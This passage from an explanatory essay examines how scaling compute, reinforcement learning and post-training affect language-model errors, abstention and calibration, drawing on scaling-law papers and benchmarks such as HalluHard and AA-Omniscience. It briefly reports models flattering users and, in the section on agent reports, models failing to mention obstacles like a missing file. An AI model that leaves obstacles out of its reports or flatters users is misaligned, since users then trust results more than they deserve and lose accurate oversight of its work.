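$$2^{1/0.34} \times 2^{1/0.28} \approx 7.7 \times 11.9 \approx 91$$

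times as much compute. If the original model had the best balance of size and data, there is no cheaper way to do it within this formula. Other increases follow from the same exponents:

| Increase in compute | Reducible loss that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 70% |
| 91 times | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 35% |
| 10,000 times | 24% |
| 1 million times | 12% |

Halving the reducible part of Chinchilla's loss would take about 540 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens. The total loss would fall only from 1.94 to 1.81, because the irreducible part would stay the same. A second halving would take about 4 trillion parameters and 200 trillion tokens.

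The factor of 91 is sensitive to the disputed exponents. If both were 0.35, for instance, it would be about 52.

Under Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much compute. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so this figure is for halving the whole loss, whereas the ninety-fold figure from Hoffmann's law is for halving only the part above 1.69. The two figures therefore shouldn't be compared as estimates of the same thing. Under Hoffmann's law, no amount of compute would halve Chinchilla's whole loss, because half of it is 0.97, well below the floor. For a 91-fold increase in compute, Kaplan's curve predicts a 20% fall in total loss, while Hoffmann's predicts about 6% for Chinchilla.

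### From loss to wrong answers

A given fall in loss can remove many errors or none. Suppose a model always gives its most probable answer, and it assigns a probability of 40% to the correct year of a battle and 45% to a wrong one. If training changes these to 46% and 44%, the loss on that token falls by 0.14 and the model answers correctly. If further training raises the probability of the correct year to 90%, the loss falls by another 0.67, but the answer stays the same.

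The loss is also an average over a very large number of tokens. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds that models learn different tokens at very different times, each in a fairly sudden step, and that the spread of these times produces the smooth loss curve. The average can therefore fall steadily while a model makes no progress on a particular fact, especially one that the training text rarely states.

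It makes sense, then, to measure accuracy itself. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters and twelve benchmarks. With a constant 20 tokens per parameter, they found that the accuracy $Q$ on a benchmark roughly follows

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

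where $A$ and $\alpha$ differ between benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the accuracy so that random guessing counts as zero. Halving $-\log Q$ turns an accuracy into its square root, so 25% becomes 50% and 81% becomes 90%. When accuracy is high, $-\log Q$ is almost the same as the share of questions the model fails to answer correctly, so halving one roughly halves the other.

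The team fitted the law to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average. Earlier methods predicted the loss and then converted it into accuracy. In a direct comparison, their relative errors averaged more than 6%, compared with 2% for the new law, because mistakes in the first step grew in the second.

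Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a version with separate terms for parameters and tokens, like Hoffmann's. Applying the halving calculation to its exponents shows how much the price depends on the task:

| Benchmark | Content | Compute to halve $-\log Q$ | Compute to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 7 times | 570 times |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 29 times | 72,000 times |
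| HumanEval | Short programs | 64 times | 1 million times |
| WebQuestions | Short factual questions | 330 times | 230 million times |

These figures are rough, especially those in the last column, which extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The law also assumes that enough compute would bring accuracy to 100%. When the researchers instead estimated the ceiling from the data, they got about 90% for one benchmark and 91% for another, possibly because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys.

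The training text also mattered. When the team trained on C4, a collection of web pages, instead of a mixture that included code and mathematics, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance at every compute budget.

### Whether small exponents put reliability out of reach

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, conclude from the scaling laws that making language models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure". Their argument starts with computer simulation, the field they both work in. A Monte Carlo simulation estimates a quantity by random sampling, and its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes $10^2 = 100$ times as much computation, which scientists already consider demanding.

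They then apply the same reasoning to Kaplan's laws, treating the loss as the error. They use an exponent of 0.1, which is generous because Kaplan's exponents are all smaller. A tenfold cut in error would take $10^{1/0.1} = 10^{10}$ times the resources. With Kaplan's exponent for compute, 0.05, it would take $10^{20}$ times as much compute.

The arithmetic correctly gives the compute needed for a tenfold cut in loss, but no one needs a cut that large. It would bring Chinchilla's loss down to about 0.19, which means giving the actual next token a typical probability of 82% across all kinds of text. Even a perfectly informed reader could not do that, because writers are not that predictable. Scientific reliability requires correct answers to scientific questions, and a model can give those without being able to predict how a stranger will phrase a sentence.

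Coveney and Succi partly anticipate this. They call the loss a "pseudo-metric" and point out that slightly mispredicting the next word often does no harm. But if the loss is a poor measure of scientific error, we cannot use its exponent to predict how much compute scientific accuracy will require.

They also maintain that DeepMind's later work leads to essentially the same conclusion. Hoffmann's formula allows a fairer version of their calculation, in which cutting the *reducible* loss tenfold takes $10^{1/0.34 + 1/0.28}$, or about 3 million, times as much compute. This is fourteen orders of magnitude less than $10^{20}$, but still far more than anyone could realistically use. With the exponents from Apple's experiments, a tenfold improvement takes anywhere from 570 times as much compute for school mathematics to 230 million times as much for short factual questions. The compute needed to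 improve by pretraining alone therefore looks hopelessly large for only some tasks.

According to the article's abstract, scaling laws limit how far models can reduce the uncertainty of their predictions. This limit is not evidence of overconfidence, because its derivation includes no comparison of confidence with accuracy. A model with a high loss can be well calibrated, as in the earlier example of a model that assigns every text the same probability.

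Coveney and Succi also offer an explanation for the small exponents. Neural networks turn bell-curve inputs into outputs with other distributions. If these have *fat tails*, meaning that extreme values are common, averages settle very slowly as data grows. Such a limit would be more general than a fitted curve. However, they acknowledge that outputs can depart from the bell curve without having fat tails, and that the functions most networks now use tend to protect against fat tails. They do not derive the observed exponents from the theory, so the exponents remain measurements of particular training methods.

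Those measurements depend on the training method. At equal compute, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 19% lower than Gopher's because DeepMind divided the compute budget differently. Achieving the same reduction by moving along Hoffmann's best curve would take nearly four times as much compute. Statistical theory suggests that still steeper curves are possible. Under simplified assumptions, Hoffmann and colleagues expected both exponents to be about 0.5, in which case halving the reducible loss would take 16 times as much compute instead of 91. They urged researchers to look for methods that raise the exponents. Many changes to the method have little effect on loss. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 and found that the loss barely changed.

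The calculation also leaves out reasoning models, as its authors state. The exponents for pretraining loss do not set a limit on what pretraining can achieve when combined with reinforcement learning and test-time compute.

### Training for longer on the same text

All these laws assume a supply of fresh text. The second halving for Chinchilla would need about 200 trillion tokens, and a developer who runs out of new text has to train on the same text again.

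Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, to find out what repetition is worth. One model with 8.7 billion parameters went over 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that saw 178 billion different tokens once. To describe how the benefit declines, the team replaced the number of tokens in Hoffmann's formula with an effective number,

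$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right),$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $R$ is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and $R^{*}$ is a fitted constant of about 15. The exponential term shrinks as repetitions add up, so each pass contributes less than the one before:

| Passes over the text | Value in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times the original |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
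| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 100 | 16.0 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

No number of passes over the same text can do better than a single pass over sixteen times as much fresh text. With Hoffmann's exponent, the penalty for finite data, one of the two penalties, would therefore never fall below $16^{-0.28}$, or 46%, of its value after one pass.

Even this is optimistic, because the formula leaves out the harm repetition can do. In runs with 44 passes, Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss start rising partway through. Chai and Xiong's small models showed the same turning point. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a term for this overfitting. In its formula, repeated tokens still help, but the penalty grows faster than the number of repetitions and is worse for larger models. Repetition can work better in post-training, where developers use far less data. *Data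 Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training repeatedly on a smaller set of long worked solutions can beat adding new ones.

Very long pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, even when the pretraining loss keeps improving. Springer, Goyal and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion (*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, 2025). After both were tuned to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the parameters becoming more sensitive to change as pretraining continues, so that later tuning damages more of what the model has learned.

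This is the clearest case of longer training making the finished model worse, but the longer run was extreme, at about 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla and about 170 for the much larger Olmo 3. The training recipe may also be partly responsible, since *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) links the damage to the learning rate, which developers can adjust. A heavily trained small model also takes little compute to run, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that such a model can be the best use of a compute budget that must also cover generating many answers to each question.

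### How reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning depends less on a stock of text, and its scaling curve has a different shape. The levelling-off that Khatri and colleagues found on mathematics problems fits an S-curve for the success rate $R$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. If $B$ is 1, reaching 90% of the possible gain takes $9C_{\text{mid}}$, and reaching 99% takes $99C_{\text{mid}}$.

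The ceiling is hard to locate until a run gets close to it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler law in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the measured part of the curves almost perfectly. Both also predicted mathematics results reliably up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but predictions for coding and planning varied more. The simpler law must eventually fail because it would predict scores above 100%, but it is not possible to tell when from how well it fits the existing results.

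*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with a lower pretraining loss consistently scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss therefore helps predict later success on these problems, even though it is not an error rate.

OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models give an idea of how much compute it takes to reduce error. For o1, about 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from roughly 33% to 66%. About 100 times as much test-time compute raised it from 20% to 80%. At the rate for reinforcement learning, going from 20% to 80% would take around 10,000 times as much training compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as compute grew 10,000-fold. These figures are read from graphs with few labels, and they cover one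 kind of problem.

Such increases were affordable at first because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by only 9%. If it costs as much as pretraining, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggests that the two costs were equal for its model Grok 4 by July 2025.

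Much of the gain also comes from longer reasoning, which reinforcement learning teaches models to use well. Epoch AI's test results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet give a rough estimate of how much, assuming the model started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, accuracy rose by 34 percentage points. About 6 of those points would have come without longer answers, and the other 28 came from reasoning up to 30 times as long, which takes extra compute every time a user asks a question.

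Models trained with reinforcement learning can be improved without more training. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, combined two saved versions of a model from the same training run, one more accurate and the other more concise. They worked out how each had changed since the start of the run, kept the main part of the accurate version's changes, and filled in the rest from the concise one. This took about 40 seconds on a single GPU for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The combined model scored 54.17% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 50.83% for the best of 19 saved versions.

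That difference is only four correct answers out of 120 (65 instead of 61), as the researchers sampled four answers to each of the test's 30 problems. The average over nine mathematics benchmarks is better evidence. It was about two points higher than the accurate version's, with gains on all nine benchmarks, and the answers were shorter. The researchers do not claim that every pair of saved versions will improve in this way. But if the result holds up, the best score along a training curve understates what the same training has already made possible.

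### What a power law does to the argument

A developer who follows Hoffmann's law and increases compute a thousandfold should expect 35% of the reducible loss to remain. The law therefore predicts that errors will persist after such an increase even when the algorithm works as usual. Their persistence doesn't show whether premise 2, that developers have done enough training, is true.

A curve that stopped falling well above the irreducible loss would be better evidence of a fault than a slow decline is. Repeated text and reinforcement learning both produce curves that level off, and developers then have to change something other than the amount of compute. The measured curves for pretraining on fresh text are still falling.

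Nevertheless, a method that would eventually make models reliable enough can require more compute than developers can afford. A one-off improvement such as Chinchilla's reduces the compute needed by about the same factor, nearly four, whatever the target loss. A method that makes the scaling curve steeper reduces it by a larger factor the lower the target. Raising both of Hoffmann's exponents to 0.5 would reduce the compute needed to halve the reducible loss by a factor of about six, and the compute needed to cut it tenfold by a factor of more than 300. Developers who want much more reliable models therefore have good reason to look for a new method, even if the current one would get there eventually.

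This defence of current algorithms covers only half of premise 3. The scaling laws describe loss, accuracy and success rates, but they do not predict whether a model's confidence will match its accuracy. Slow scaling can explain why a model still gets many questions wrong, but not why it would be sure of its wrong answers.

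## What happened to errors and overconfidence as models grew

Scaling laws come from experiments in which researchers vary the compute and keep the rest of the method fixed. Between generations of released models, a company usually changes the training data, the rewards in reinforcement learning and the tools a model can use, as well as the compute, and it rarely publishes the details. Whether errors fall or persist from one generation to the next, the comparison therefore doesn't show what effect the extra compute had. Comparing different sizes within one model family comes closer to isolating that effect, because a company tends to build those models around the same time with similar methods.

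### Early tests on which larger models did worse

Some of the first evidence that scaling does not reliably reduce errors came from TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions, such as those about the effects of cracking your knuckles a lot. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Training on human text can have this effect because a model that imitates web text better also repeats more of its misconceptions.

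The Inverse Scaling Prize, the contest that Bengio and Hu cited, produced eleven tasks on which larger models did worse. One task redefines π as 462 and then asks for its first digit, and larger models were more likely to answer 3. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tested models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much compute as any in the contest, on the same eleven tasks (*Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, 2022). On six of the tasks, performance fell at first and then recovered as models grew. Only four still got steadily worse. So a trend over one range of model sizes, whether a decline or an improvement, does not reliably predict the trend over the next range.

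*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and transforming information. The larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers. They also left far fewer questions unanswered, so they more often gave a plausible wrong answer where an earlier model would have given none. People who checked the answers frequently overlooked the mistakes. In the GPT series, size and tuning increased together, so it is hard to tell which of the two made the models leave fewer questions unanswered.

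OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, comes closer to a test of pretraining. OpenAI presented it as a step forward in scaling up pretraining, and it did not use long written reasoning. On SimpleQA, the company reported that the earlier GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 61.8% wrongly, while GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% correctly and 37.1% wrongly. The error rate fell sharply, but GPT-4.5 was hardly any more likely to abstain instead of answering wrongly. The figures imply that it abstained on only 0.4% of all questions and gave wrong answers to 99% of those it did not answer correctly, compared with about 100% for GPT-4o.

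### Errors in longer answers with citations

Short factual questions have since become too easy for models that can search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, and that about 3% of that test's questions are faulty. The paper introduces a harder test based on professional work, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims.

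In the first three fields, an automated judge samples up to five claims from each answer, looks for the source cited for each claim and, where possible, reads its full text. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source does not support what the model attributes to it. In programming, the judge counts a whole answer as a hallucination if its code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. To validate the judge, two graduate students checked more than 120 claims by hand. The judge agreed with them on 97% of references and 88% of judgements about content.

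This standard is stricter than SimpleQA's because a true statement credited to the wrong paper also counts against the model. The rates below can be used to compare models, but they are not error rates in the usual sense.

| Model | Average | Programming | Legal cases | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9% | 54.7% | 63.5% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
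| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 36.8% | 46.4% | 72.7% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 62.5% | 67.1% | 95.7% | 92.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 37.2% | 51.8% | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
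| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |

Within the GPT-5 family, the average fell by 13 points from the smallest model to the largest. The drop varied widely by field, from more than 20 points on legal cases and programming to only 6 on research papers and less than 3 on medical guidelines, where GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5-mini. Among the Claude models, the average fell by nearly 20 points from Haiku to Opus, although Fan and colleagues rank these models by capability, not by a known size.

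The average fell another 13 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, as much as it fell from the smallest GPT-5 to the largest. Size alone evidently doesn't account for the progress between generations, but the test can't separate the effects of better data, better rewards and more compute.

Reasoning helped some models but not others. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% at the lowest reasoning setting, but it did not fall steadily with more reasoning. It was 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the high one. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, and the reasoning version of DeepSeek's model was no better on average than the ordinary one. Fan and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes answers longer and more detailed, so they contain more claims that can be wrong.

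### What web search fixes

Web search made the largest difference of all, halving the average rate for Opus 4.5. The results on research questions show which failures it removed:

| Model | Wrong references | Content the source does not support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

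With search, both models nearly always cited a real source correctly, but they still attributed claims to sources that did not contain them. GPT-5.2 did this in about half of its claims. Another model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark includes "time-sensitive knowledge", when its questions must have answers that do not change over time. The paper is real, so a reader who checked only that it exists would miss the error.

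Part of the remaining failure is technical, because many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. Claude cited encyclopaedias more often, while GPT cited research papers more often, which may explain why search helped Claude more. Search did not help in every field. With it, Opus 4.5's rate rose slightly in programming, as did GPT-5.2's on legal cases.

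These gains are not evidence about training, but the remaining failures suggest that more knowledge would not fix every error. A model can misreport the right document even when it has the text in its context, and storing more facts in its parameters would not obviously prevent that.

### Uneven progress

Errors have fallen much faster in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test run by the research institute Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

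If the accuracy law from Apple's experiments is any guide, more pretraining compute cannot have produced this rise on its own. In that law, $-\log Q$, where $Q$ is accuracy, shrinks as compute grows. Here it fell from about 3.0 to 0.024, a factor of more than 120. Even on school mathematics, the benchmark that responded best to compute, such a fall would take more than 500,000 times as much pretraining compute. This extrapolation is crude, because the problems are different and Epoch AI revised the set, but no developer increased pretraining compute by anything close to that amount in 14 months. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers are more likely explanations, so much of the improvement probably came from changing how models learn and work.

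The analysis of 50 documented quirks and flaws by Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague, described earlier, shows that some weaknesses can last much longer than others. According to Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article for the Russian magazine TechInsider, models stopped reasoning at excessive length about simple arithmetic within six weeks of the first report, but a stereotype of Black women as resilient persisted for more than three years. Two years after publication, about 60% of the traits were still noticeable in new models.

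Weaknesses changed at different rates as models grew, which suggests that compute matters less than whether developers target a flaw and whether the training data and rewards encourage it. Flattery of the user, one of the three traits that grew stronger, has at least one known cause in the rewards. After withdrawing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate approval.

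The newest models in that analysis had almost stopped inventing academic references. In HalluHard, however, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 without web search got the reference wrong for 28% and 39% of their claims about research. The results may differ because HalluHard counts misattributed references as well as invented ones, and because its models date from 2025, whereas Queen's newest came out in late 2026. Developers may also have prepared for the widely cited prompts.

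### Guessing and abstaining

AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs, provides the clearest comparisons of how models behave when they lack an answer. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. In the first results, from November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but Grok 4 guessed less often when it lacked an answer, with a hallucination rate of 64% compared with 81% for GPT-5.

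Knowledge seems to grow with scale. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's accuracy might come from its number of parameters and its pretraining compute. But greater knowledge sometimes does little to reduce guessing, as Google's models showed. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, yet its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate fell by 38 points in the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

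The rate did not change when Google released a much more knowledgeable model, but fell sharply in an update to that model. Google has not explained the drop. An adjustment in post-training is a plausible cause, since it can alter when a model declines to answer without teaching it new facts.

By mid-2026, models of similar general ability differed enormously. The blog post arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) lists these hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience:

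| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% |

GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, scored only four points below GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis' overall index of ability. Artificial Analysis also reported that GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience at one point that year, at 57%. If its hallucination rate at that setting was also about 86%, it answered 37% of all questions incorrectly and left only about 6% unanswered or partly answered.

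The post's writer blames model size, arguing that very large models trained on many facts learn to always have an answer. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but comparing them can't establish this, because they come from different companies and differ in much more than size. The post also relies on guesses about the closed models' sizes, and its own experiment is a single programming question. The results for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro support the weaker conclusion that greater knowledge does not by itself make a model abstain more often.

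Very small models can have very low hallucination rates, at least if they don't also have to be knowledgeable. In another set of results, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model can only achieve that rate by abstaining from nearly every question it can't answer.

### The results of late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a new version. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as before, but the company removed questions that had become too easy, and the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company had also changed the AA-Omniscience grading in August, as part of an update that Artificial Analysis (2026) said had slightly raised scores overall. Small differences between mid-2026 and late-2026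 figures may therefore come from changes to the test, but large ones probably do not, because a question that a strong model answers correctly is not counted in its hallucination rate.

On the new version, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon came second with 11%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) attributes the lower figure to Carbon, but that figure matches the one Artificial Analysis lists for Argon. But Argon must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, because its net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) was not among the top three.

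Carbon had the highest net score, 54 out of 100. Together with its hallucination rate of 11%, this implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes the score as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable, but most of the shortfall comes from questions that Carbon did not try to answer or answered only in part.

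The same arithmetic gives a full breakdown for Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the new version of the test. The figures in this table are rounded, and those for the first two models come from the older version.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or unanswered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
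| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers than Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. It is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a correct one. Fable 5.1 improved on GPT-5 mainly by answering more questions correctly, since it still gave wrong answers instead of declining on most of the rest. Carbon also answered more questions correctly than GPT-5, but it reduced wrong answers much further than Fable 5.1 did by declining to answer more often.

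Training on the test questions is unlikely to explain much of these results. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions, so developers could have trained on them, but across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

Carbon's results count against one version of the argument about inadequate algorithms, which is that current methods cannot produce a knowledgeable model that usually abstains instead of guessing wrongly. But the results concern short factual questions, and a model that abstains on those may still make unsupported claims in a long answer.

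Fan and colleagues found that models abstained far more often on short questions than in the long conversations of HalluHard. Some of the 350 short questions were about obscure artworks, papers and facts, and others were about invented ones. Models were also better at recognising invented works than at recognising when they didn't know enough about obscure real ones. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 abstained more, while DeepSeek's model abstained less.

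### Confidence in percentages

Abstention rates don't show whether a model's stated confidence is accurate. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy for 11 models from 2024 and 2025, following a preregistered analysis plan. The questions covered general knowledge, science, logic, reading and the detection of false answers, along with a new test called LifeEval. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

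This average combines errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%. On easier questions in science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the small Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident. Psychologists have long observed this *hard-easy effect* in people. It arises when confidence drops more slowly than accuracy as questions become harder.

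Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary the difficulty while keeping everything else the same. A model learns a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. It has to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the correct probability. For a guess of $k$ years and a margin of $r$, it is

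$$P = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. Nobody can know when a particular person will die, so even the best possible guesses succeed only 56.8% of the time on average. A well-calibrated model has to recognise this uncertainty and report it.

The models lowered their confidence as the task became harder, but by much too little. With a margin of 20 years, they stated an average confidence of 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. With a margin of one year, they stated 34.2%, and the true probability was 9.6%.

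The five models sold as reasoning models did far better than the six ordinary chat models:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The two groups' guesses were about equally accurate, so nearly all of the difference lies in their confidence. The confidence of Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, hardly changed with the margin, so its overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1's confidence changed almost as much as it should have. The study shows that developers had produced well-calibrated models for this task by 2025, but not that reasoning caused the improvement, because the groups also differ in age, size and training.

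The cleanest comparison of size is between two versions of Llama 3.1 on LifeEval. The version with 8 billion parameters had a 48.4% chance of success and stated a confidence of 59.9%. The version with 70 billion had a 53.5% chance and stated 72.0%. Accuracy improved with size, but calibration got worse, as overconfidence rose from 11.5 to 18.5 points. One pair of models on one unusual task can't establish a general rule.

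The hard-easy effect also complicates any claim that overconfidence has persisted. Test designers remove questions that models have mastered and add harder ones, as Artificial Analysis did in October. If models' confidence changes too little with difficulty, they will be overconfident on each new test, even if they would be underconfident on the questions people ordinarily ask. To find out whether calibration has improved, researchers would need to compare old and new models on the same questions over a wide range of difficulty.

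The study has its own weaknesses. To compare all 11 models on the same questions, the researchers kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. They also excluded 54 responses in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", although hedging is a way of expressing doubt. The life tables may have been in the models' training data, which could have made LifeEval easier than other tasks that require a probability.

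### Reports that leave out obstacles

When a model works as an agent, its user often sees only a final report. If the report omits a problem, the user will trust the result more than it deserves, regardless of the model's internal estimate. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

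OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Instructions do not change a model's parameters, so in many of these cases the models must already have been able to report the obstacle, but their training had not made them do so by default.

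## Facts that the training data state rarely or never

In the cases just described, the models had encountered the obstacle and could have reported it. But often a model lacks the relevant information because its training text never contained it. Learning theory offers a way to estimate how large these gaps are and how many errors they cause in a base model.

### Estimating what the text leaves out

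A model can work out some facts it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example that 572 is smaller than 120,523, which follows from a rule that a model can learn from other numbers. Arbitrary facts, such as what a particular woman had for lunch last Tuesday or the day a stranger was born, do not follow from any rule, so a model can know them only if the training text states them.

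To isolate the effect of missing facts, Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text contains no errors, the world does not change, and each document states at most one arbitrary fact. They must then estimate how many facts the text lacks, because nobody can count missing facts directly.

The statistician I. J. Good published a solution in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of a sample made up of items that occur in it exactly once approximates the probability that the next item will be new. This works because an item removed at random is missing from the rest of the sample only if it occurred once, so the share of such items is the probability that a slightly smaller sample would have missed it.

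For facts, this share is the *singleton rate*:

$$\text{sr} = \frac{\text{number of facts stated exactly once}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of all statements of that kind, including repetitions. Suppose a text contains ten statements of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for two people who appear only in an obituary. The singleton rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%, although half of the four people are singletons. About a fifth of any further statements should then concern people whose birthdays the text has not yet given. Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate, but its error shrinks as the sample grows.

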